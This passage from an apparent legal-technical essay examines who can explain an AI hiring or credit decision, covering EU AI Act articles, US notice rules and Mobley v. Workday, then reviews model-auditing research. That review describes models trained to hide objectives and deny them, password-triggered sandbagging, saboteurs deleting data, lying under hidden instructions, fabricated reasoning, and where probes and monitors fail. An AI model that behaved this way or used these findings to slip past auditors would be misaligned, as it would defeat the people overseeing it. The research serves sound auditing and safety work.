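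The trade-secret limit in Article 25 is oddly drafted. Paragraph 5 protects trade secrets against paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4. Paragraph 3 covers manufacturers whose products contain AI and doesn't require anyone to share information, so the reference may be a slip. Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that component suppliers should help "without compromising" their trade secrets, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A recital can guide a court's reading of an article but doesn't bind in the same way. A vendor therefore has an argument that a supplier can't use trade secrecy to refuse access the vendor needs. But it would have to make that argument against a supplier it depends on, and it would probably accept the supplier's standard terms instead. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, may publish model contract terms, but they would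 be voluntary.

If the warehouse company gives its recruiters a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs instead of using a vendor's model, it is putting the chatbot to a high-risk use and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate. Since the 2026 amendment, this expressly includes, where relevant, sharing technical documentation and known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. This is the most concrete access right in the article, but the original provider can avoid it by clearly specifying that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, which might take only a sentence in the terms of use.

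#### From the vendor to the employer

Article 13 requires the vendor to supply instructions that let the employer interpret the tool's output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the tool's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. That qualifier gives the vendor a lot of discretion. A tool that prints the model's own justification beside the score arguably provides such information, even if that justification doesn't describe how the model produced the score.

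Under Article 26, the employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, and must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The warehouse company probably controls a log of scores and times. The vendor has the prompts, and the Act sets the same six-month minimum for logs under a provider's control. If an applicant starts a claim in month seven, the input an expert would need to rerun the model may no longer exist.

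#### From the employer to the applicant

Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

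The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. AlgoSoc reads this as giving priority to the GDPR right to an explanation of automated decisions. If the score effectively decided the matter, as in *SCHUFA*, the applicant would use the GDPR. Article 86 matters most when a recruiter gave the score some weight but also exercised judgement.

The warehouse company can explain the tool's role without help. The tool scored her CV at 54, the cut-off was 60, and the recruiter saw the score and the justification but didn't interview her. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain because the recruiter relied on the score, and the company doesn't know what made it low. If the recruiter had also read the CV and preferred people who had run a night shift, the company could say so. The company can pass on the model's comment about recent experience,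 which may be wrong, and it could ask the vendor to rerun the prompt without the gap, but it can't find out whether the model inferred an illness.

Employers that rely most on the model are therefore least able to explain their decisions. Article 86 doesn't require a mechanistic explanation. A company could probably satisfy it with an honest account of the procedure and a tested statement about the gap, but the applicant would still not know whether she had a discrimination claim.

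### Reasons and notices in the United States

American federal law has no general rule that an employer must tell applicants why it rejected them. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

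The official commentary on Regulation B describes acceptable ways of choosing which reasons to give. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. In the short lending formula used earlier, the score is 2 × years in the job − missed payments, and the pass mark is 6. Suppose people who only just pass average 3.5 years and half a missed payment, so they gain 7 points and lose 0.5. An applicant with three years and one missed payment gains 6 and loses 1. That is 1 point worse than average on years and 0.5 points worse on missed payments, so the lender would list length of employment first. The lender needn't say how or why that factor counted against the applicant. It can therefore name a factor without revealing its weight, which is probably why Regulation B can manage without a trade-secret exception.

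The method relies on each factor having its own points. A language model that reads a year of bank statements doesn't assign points to factors, so the lender has to find the reasons another way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. In a 2023 circular, it said that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it applies even if the bureau changes or withdraws the circulars.

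This approach makes the lender bear the whole risk of choosing a model it can't explain, whereas the European one depends on who in the supply chain could explain the model. A lender with enough customers can demand explanations from its vendor or buy a simpler product. But a lender that gets the reasons wrong may never find out, because the applicant can't check them either.

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed an AI Act that extended the duty to give reasons to hiring decisions, but it later postponed the Act's effective date. As passed, the Act required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and how much the AI system contributed. Developers had to give deployers documentation, but neither developers nor deployers had to disclose trade secrets.

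California has two relevant sets of rules. The first, its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology, covers job applicants as well as consumers. From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply when they use the technology for significant decisions. A person can then ask how the technology processed their data to produce an output about them and how the business used that output, though the business may leave out trade secrets. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A recruiter counts as human involvement only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The warehouse recruiter, who glanced at a score, probably doesn't meet that test, so the applicant could ask for this explanation.

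The other set, in force since October 2025, applies the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. It gives applicants no right to an explanation, but it makes employers keep data from these systems for four years, which would preserve far more evidence than the six months required in Europe. It also defines an employer's "agent" to include anyone who exercises a traditional employer function, even through an automated system. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, notes that this wording closely follows a federal judge's reasoning in the main American case about hiring software.

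### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through the hiring platform of Workday, a business software company, and got none of them. Some rejections came within an hour of his application and outside business hours, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a case history from Clearinghouse. In February 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California and named no employer as a defendant.

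Employment discrimination law mostly covers employers, so Mobley had to show that it also covered Workday. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July 2024 she rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, since the federal statutes define an employer to include its agents. His surviving federal claims were for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent.

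Lin distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. An employer could use a spreadsheet to remove everyone over forty without handing any part of the decision to the spreadsheet's maker. In the passage that Seyfarth quotes, Lin found that Workday's tools allegedly did a traditional hiring job by rejecting some candidates at the screening stage and recommending others.

An agent normally works under the principal's control. Chang argues that employers have this control over Workday even though they can't inspect its decision rules. They can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual recommendations, and agency law is about the right to control, not how often it is used. That seems right as a reading of agency law, but it means the law can treat an employer as controlling a tool whose workings the employer can't examine.

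#### What the plaintiffs asked to see

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead as a preliminary nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. That July Lin added to the collective applicants whom employers had scored or screened with AI features from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Workday objected that HiredScore used different algorithms, and she left that question for later.

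Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler issued the main ruling on disclosure on 29 May 2026. The plaintiffs wanted the data, code and results from Workday's tests of its own tools for bias. Beeler did not rule on whether they could see the code or weights that score applicants. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, therefore overstates the request when it describes the test material as the heart of the company's algorithmic method.

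She refused the request because attorney–client privilege covered the material. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the tests to give legal advice, and Workday had restricted access to people who needed the material for that advice. The plaintiffs argued that privilege protects communications, not facts, and that code written by data scientists is technical work. They also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" and showing some test data to an outside auditor. Beeler relied on an earlier case in which raw data was not privileged but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it were. Favro reports in *AI Governance* that Beeler did think the tests had some value as evidence. Lin upheld the decision on 24 June.

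This protection is stronger than trade secrecy, which didn't stop the court in *Flores* from letting an expert read Northpointe's models. A company that wants to keep its bias tests from applicants now has a good reason to have lawyers run them. Houston Harbaugh recommends this, but warns that a company that cites the results in its defense may have to hand over the data behind them.

Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data about applicants. In her view, Workday did not control the data because its contracts didn't entitle it to obtain the data on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to sort it out between them. The plaintiffs did get Workday's federal filings about its own workforce, because Workday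 uses the same tools in its hiring.

The refusal of applicant data may hurt the plaintiffs more than the loss of the tests. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 1,000 white applicants (20%) and 120 of 1,000 Black applicants (12%), a ratio of 0.6. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidelines, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The plaintiffs could calculate that ratio without the model's weights, but they would need applicants' records and outcomes, and each of Workday's more than 10,000 business customers holds some of them.

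How the tools work could still matter later. A defendant can answer an age claim based on disparate impact by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and Workday could hardly prove that without showing what its tools rely on. The disability claim raises the question more directly, because in March 2026 the plaintiffs alleged that the tools used gaps in employment and medical leave as data points, according to HR Dive (2026). This closely resembles the warehouse applicant's problem, and the statistics wouldn't show whether a tool had treated a gap as a sign of illness.

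Workday denies liability. In July 2026, Judge Lin refused to let it immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

#### How far agency reaches

The agent theory might make the vendor in the warehouse example liable, but it probably doesn't extend to the developer. Chang would exempt a publisher of open weights, because the employer runs the model itself and delegates nothing to the publisher. The position of a closed model's developer is less clear, because it runs the model and produces the score. A claimant could argue that the vendor passed the employer's decision on to the developer. But the developer answers whatever prompt arrives and may not know that it is screening job applicants. Chang compares Workday with OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in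 which a ChatGPT user wrote the prompt and judged the answer, and the developer here looks more like OpenAI.

Other applicants have brought a claim that depends less on who made the decision. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, they sued the maker of a recommendation tool under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. If the federal act applies, an employer must give an applicant a copy of the tool's report before rejecting them because of it. The warehouse applicant would then see her score and perhaps the data behind it in time to dispute them, but not how the model used the data to produce the score.

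### Should the developer have to explain?

The best argument for moving the duty is that only the developer can examine the model from the inside. Everyone else in the table can at most test it from outside. The CJEU closed a similar gap in *SCHUFA* by making the credit agency answer for its score. Incentives are another reason to move the duty. If an employer must explain a score but can't investigate it, the easiest response is to forward the model's own justification. The developer could find out whether such justifications are accurate, but has no legal reason to check them for any particular applicant.

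Developers can object that they don't know the context of use. Vadlamani and colleagues note that people use the same model for different work, such as planning lessons and writing software, which makes it hard to audit across all its uses. The developer in the example doesn't know the cut-off, whether the recruiter ever overrides a score, or what local employment law allows. A correct account of why the model produced 54 wouldn't explain why the warehouse company rejects people who score 54. It would also be enormously expensive if every rejected applicant could demand a patching experiment.

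I would not dismiss the objection, but it is weaker for a single disputed decision than it is for the model as a whole.

The prompt contained most of the context that shaped the score, including the job description, hiring guidelines and CV. The vendor can send the developer that prompt again, with the settings and model version, and ask a narrow question, such as whether the score depended on an inference that the applicant had been ill.

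The developer could then use a probe to look for the model's representation of illness. It would run the CV without the gap, which scored 63, and copy only the illness-related activations from that run into the original one. If the score rose from 54 to 62, recovering eight of the nine points, the inference about illness would explain most of the gap's effect on her score. If it rose only to 55, missing experience would be the more likely reason. The developer can do this without knowing anything about the cut-off or the recruiter.

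Dividing the duty therefore makes more sense than shifting all of it. The employer would explain the procedure, the cut-off and the recruiter's part. The vendor would keep the prompt and run the black-box tests, and the developer would answer specific questions that those tests couldn't settle. Involving the developer only in disputed decisions would limit the cost, and it could report its results without releasing any weights. The applicant would still have to trust what the developer said about its own model.

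Article 25(4) already provides for a contract that could contain such a duty. Legislators would have to extend it to cover the help an employer needs under Article 86, as well as the help a vendor needs for its own compliance. They would also have to set a period for keeping prompts and old model versions, since a developer can't rerun the version that scored the applicant after deleting it.

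## What auditors found with and without model internals

If outsiders could answer the applicant's question by testing the model without seeing its internals, nobody would need the developer's help. Researchers have run many experiments on this since 2025, and the results depend on what the auditor wants to know. Some auditors want to measure behaviour, such as whether a hiring tool passes men more often than women. Others suspect deception, either by a developer that tampers with the evidence or by a model that hides an ability or objective. The rejected applicant wants an explanation of one decision.

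### The case for more access and the case for a minimum

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every input, so they choose the ones they think matter and may miss rare failures. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the flaw in place. Casper and colleagues also distrust black-box explanations of individual decisions, because methods that vary the input often fail to identify which feature caused the output.

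In their view, white-box access gives an auditor better ways to find faults. The auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show. White-box access can also supply evidence that a fault is absent. For example, test conversations can reveal that a chatbot panders to its users' politics, but they can't rule it out. If no classifier could predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be much better evidence that it doesn't pander.

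In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask what minimum access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so only the trained model gives firm evidence about the system people will use. They conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model, because querying exposes few secrets, the same test works on models with different architectures, and the auditor can try situations that have not come up yet.

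Cen and Alur think auditors sometimes need more than black-box access. They suggest working out how much more by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption (say, that a hiring tool treats two groups alike), decides how much risk of wrongly rejecting it is acceptable, and works out what evidence the test would require.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, mainly over how far to trust a model's outputs. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, whereas Casper and colleagues expect that some developers could game them. This disagreement matters because most third-party evaluators currently have only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues.

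### Measuring behaviour

Both papers argue mostly from principle and earlier research. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps auditors and compared it with the benefit of data and computing power, which auditors are also often short of. For each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks to act as the auditor. They call these networks probes, although the networks are more flexible than the linear probes described earlier.

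Goyal and colleagues varied how much of the target model a probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters the probe had. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the target's output. The next level added the numbers behind that output (a raw score for a classifier, word probabilities for a language model), and further levels added the hidden layers one by one, starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

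The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes. Each probe estimated the gaps of classifiers it had not seen, using between 4 and 100 queries. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large.

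This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference in the tool's outputs. Suppose a hiring tool would pass 40% of one group and 30% of another in the long run. An auditor who submits 50 CVs from each group will typically misestimate the gap by about 9.5 percentage points through chance, almost as much as the 10-point gap. With 5,000 CVs from each group, the typical error falls to about one point. Reading the tool's weights does not reduce this error, so Cen and Alur's minimum looks about right for this purpose, provided the auditor gets enough queries.

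Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether an auditor could find a problem that an average can hide because it affects few people. They trained networks on simulated patients to predict death within a month of a brain haemorrhage. One network learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. For that group, about 4% of patients, it predicted odds of death roughly a fifth of those predicted by a network trained on correct records. In other networks, they planted an unusual relationship, such as a risk that rises only once a laboratory value passes a threshold.

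The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. When it could run calculations, it found the mistreated subgroup in all 6 runs and the planted relationship in all 39, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It did equally well whether the calculations could use the weights or only the network's predictions. When it couldn't run calculations and had the weights printed in its prompt, it was reliable on networks of 353 weights but not on networks of 3,457.

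Access to the weights added nothing here because the networks had at most 20 numerical inputs, and a program can test every variation of them that matters. A language model that reads CVs isn't limited to a short list of inputs, so an auditor could still miss a phrase that lowers a small group's scores. Casper and colleagues' point about untested inputs therefore still holds for the models that most concern them.

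### Detecting faked responses

In Goyal and colleagues' second task, the auditor submits a query and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different one. For instance, the auditor submits the details of an applicant the model would reject, and the developer returns the model's acceptance of a similar applicant. To make the fakes hard to spot, the researchers substituted the closest query that got the opposite prediction with similar confidence. They used the probe to classify each response as honest or dishonest.

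They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same kind of measure researchers used to validate COMPAS, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here, each faked response is paired with each honest one, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the probe gives the faked response the higher suspicion score. If a probe scores three faked responses at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones at 0.5 and 0.2, the faked response scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC doesn't measure how many honest responses an auditor would wrongly call fake, which depends on the cutoff score the auditor chooses.

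With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. An "accept" looks the same for every applicant who receives one. Averaged over data amounts and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer is nearest the input, so it probably keeps details that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

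These results contradict the claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful, and Cen is an author of both papers. The guarantee holds only if the auditor knows that each response came from the deployed model on the submitted input, which the auditor can't confirm by querying through a developer's interface. But even with internals, the average AUROC is only about 0.69, which is far too weak to accuse a developer of fraud over a single response. Goyal and colleagues expect several consistent layers to be harder to fake than one output, but they did not test this, because the developer in the experiment made no attempt to disguise the activations, which came from the substitute input.

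An auditor who controls the machine that runs the model wouldn't need such a detector, because rerunning the query would expose the fake. An auditor without access to the model's internals could do a similar check with a deployer's records by resubmitting real applications and comparing the scores with those the applicants originally received, allowing for any randomness in the model's answers.

### Finding what a model conceals

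Training can also make a model deceptive. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and other people try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

The flaw concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training in place of human raters. These models may favour features that no user asked for, and the target model's hidden objective was to exploit such biases. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The researchers first trained the target on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as favouring film recommendations, needless decimal places and reminders to vote. They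 then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to act on most of these biases and hide the reason. They left five out of that stage to check whether the model would also exploit biases it knew only from the documents. Further training taught it to deny the objective when questioned.

Three of the four teams found the objective, and those teams had both the weights and the training data. The fourth could only query the model through an API and, as Goyal and colleagues note, did not find it. This result doesn't isolate the value of the weights, because access to the training data could also explain the difference. Anyone who searched that data for "reward model" could read documents that described the biases outright. The sparse autoencoder used in the game to read the model's internals was also trained on those documents.

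Later versions of the game help a little to separate the two. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent replaced the human teams and could chat with the target, search the training data and use interpretability tools. Single agents tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis and found the objective in only 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both interpretability and the data search were key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model might be lower.

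Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the target on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, so that anyone could study it. They tried two black-box tricks from the original game: having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue a third-person description of an assistant behaving oddly. In the original game, the first trick revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%, but in the new model they almost never did.

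A ready-made sparse autoencoder, which had never trained on the invented documents, was more promising. One of its features activated when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimals or urged people to vote. But the same feature also responds to chemistry and to writing about machine learning. The researchers already knew what to look for and did not run a game, so it is unclear whether a team without that knowledge would have recognized what the feature indicated.

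Natural-language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable descriptions, provide better evidence that internals can be enough for an audit. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, researchers reported in 2026 that agents with such a tool outperformed the baselines on an auditing benchmark and could succeed without the training data. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the audited model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. An outsider with only black-box access could not use this tool, because it needs the model's activations.

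Access to internals has given auditors a much less consistent advantage on a wider range of models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising only Anthropic's researchers. They taught each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and used either a milder or a stronger form of training against confessing it. An AI agent then investigated each model and could make ten guesses.

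The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box method in which a second language model writes many different openings and the target continues them as plain text. Tools that use internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by about four percentage points on average. When such models had also learned from conversations, no tool raised it by more than 2.1 points.

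Some of this was the agent's fault, and a better investigator might have got more out of the same evidence. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The best black-box tool also needs control over the raw prompt, which a commercial chat interface may not allow. Still, AuditBench is evidence against assuming that an auditor with activations will find more than one without them. Casper and colleagues are right that white-box access permits more tests, but an auditor who spends limited time on the less productive ones may find less.

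Internals may be unnecessary if a model doesn't try to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. A human auditor received about 2,100 transcripts of automated test conversations for these three models and two harmless ones, and identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating transcripts got lost among thousands of others.

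The hardest of these games was about sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three honest models distracting habits such as double negatives. The other team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using prompts, transcripts and probes on the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mislabelling all three honest models as sandbaggers.

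Black-box methods failed partly because the sandbaggers had been trained to imitate a weaker model's actual answers, which left little in the outputs for an auditor to notice. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, which is good evidence for Casper and colleagues' view that auditors need fine-tuning access. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. The auditors still got only two of the five models right.

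### Detecting lies

A model that conceals something may also lie in a particular reply, and the third task of Goyal and colleagues was to detect such lies. They used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and transcripts from a public dataset called Liars' Bench. The user asks the model whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had the instruction to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction. Averaged over the models, the AUROC came out roughly like this:

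| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The probe did slightly better with 100 transcripts and access to one of the model's hidden layers than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. That layer was the one nearest the output, and each layer further back added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. For this task, a developer could give an auditor nearly all the benefit of internals by supplying activations from a single layer. This is grey-box access, and it reveals far less than the weights would. The pattern didn't hold for Mistral's model, where extra transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers.

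The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With all the data and layers available, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. At 0.67, a probe gives the honest reply a higher lie score than the lie in about one pair out of three. In one test, a lie meant choosing a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on that test, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47.

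Training the probes on extra transcripts often made them slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which leaves traces in the activations even though the probes aren't given the instruction. Most lies outside a laboratory wouldn't come with such an instruction.

This should make auditors careful with Casper and colleagues' argument about evidence of absence. A probe that finds no sign of deception may have been trained on the wrong kind of deception, and an auditor reassured by that result could be badly misled.

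### Explaining one decision

None of the experiments so far examined why a model gave one particular answer. The fairness task concerned averages, the auditing games concerned general traits or abilities, and a probe that flags a reply as a lie doesn't explain why the model gave it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closest to examining this in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected unexpected answers that language models gave to prompts drawn mostly from real conversations, and an AI agent made various edits to each prompt to find out what had caused the answer.

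In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number. It misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but "max" was not the maximum. Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, not from 2 to 9 as the model claimed. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it.

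Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether reading activations helps predict such results. A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

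The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The same kind of tool had worked in an auditing game, and the researchers offer a plausible reason for the difference. An implanted objective tends to show up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so it looks out of place. The cause of an ordinary answer is usually something in the prompt, so finding it in the activations is unsurprising. If a probe found that the hiring model represented illness while it read the applicant's CV, that alone would not show that illness lowered her score.

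Asking a model about its own behaviour is no substitute for examining its internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and both became much better at it. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted those changes just as well, so the researchers found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

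Their experiment also weakens the case against black-box explanations. Every correct answer came from editing a prompt and counting the results, and a complete investigation cost about $1 to $2. Repeated, controlled edits can establish that a particular feature of a prompt mattered, although Casper and colleagues had good reason to distrust methods that infer causes from a few changed inputs.

Besides closing the gap in the applicant's CV, the vendor of the hiring tool could use this method to test what happens when the gap is explained. It could add a line saying that she spent those 14 months travelling. If the model had lowered her score for missing experience, her average should stay near 54. If it rose to 62, the model had probably inferred something from the unexplained gap. The edit wouldn't reveal whether that was illness, a prison sentence or a dismissal. Adding a line about each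 of these would show how the model treats a stated illness, for example, but not whether it had inferred one from the original CV.

Testing for that inference requires changing the activations and watching the score, as in patching. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out such interventions because they would come too close to running the experiment whose result the second model had to predict. Their negative result therefore applies to reading activations, not to patching. The other experiments didn't test patching on an individual decision either, so they provide no estimate of how often an outside auditor with full access would answer the applicant's question correctly.

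## Explanations made by developers and on open-weight models

Developers have access to their models that outside auditors mostly lack. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. They got a satisfying explanation of the model's output for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

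### Tracing one answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model like Haiku has two main kinds of component. Attention layers move information from one word in the prompt to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information held at each word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how they built a replacement model that uses sparse features in place of the MLPs.

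The features belong to a network called a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer *k*, an encoder turns the model's activations into a list of feature values *a*(*k*), nearly all of them zero. Each feature can contribute to the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer *L* is therefore a sum over that layer and all the earlier ones:

ŷ(*L*) = *D*(1, *L*) *a*(1) + *D*(2, *L*) *a*(2) + … + *D*(*L*, *L*) *a*(*L*)

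Here *D*(*k*, *L*) is the decoder that carries features from layer *k* to layer *L*. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors in these estimates and the use of many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical word.

If the researchers ran this network in place of the MLPs, small errors would build up from layer to layer. So for each prompt they study, they add an "error node" equal to the difference between the network's estimate and the real MLP output, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. But nobody can interpret an error node. If a feature gets 6 units of input from features about Dallas, 2 from features about states and 2 from error nodes, a fifth of its input has no explanation.

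The researchers' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They investigated whether the model got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

1. They named each feature by looking at the text that activated it, and put features with related meanings into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital".
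2. They read the graph. The "Dallas" group activated the "Texas" group, the "capital" group activated "say a capital", and both routes led to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas.
3. They suppressed one group at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.
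4. They ran the prompt again with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the "California" features. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the best evidence for the two-step account, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would give nobody Sacramento.

Tracing can also expose a false justification. In another case study, Haiku wrote out its working for a problem as if it were calculating towards the answer, but the graph indicated that it had started from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. The rejected warehouse applicant would want this sort of check on the hiring model's remark about her lack of recent experience.

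### How closely the replacement matched

The replacement was a fairly rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku, compared with about 11.5% for a small 18-layer research model. Without the error nodes, the research model's replacement chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. Haiku's larger reconstruction error suggests that its replacement would match the original less often, although a larger error does not always mean fewer matches.

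Adding the errors back makes the outputs agree, but it doesn't make the two models compute in the same way. To test how similarly they compute, the researchers made the same change inside the replacement and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical). The differences grew over the following layers, and the predicted size of an effect could be badly wrong, so the team relied on experiments on Haiku itself.

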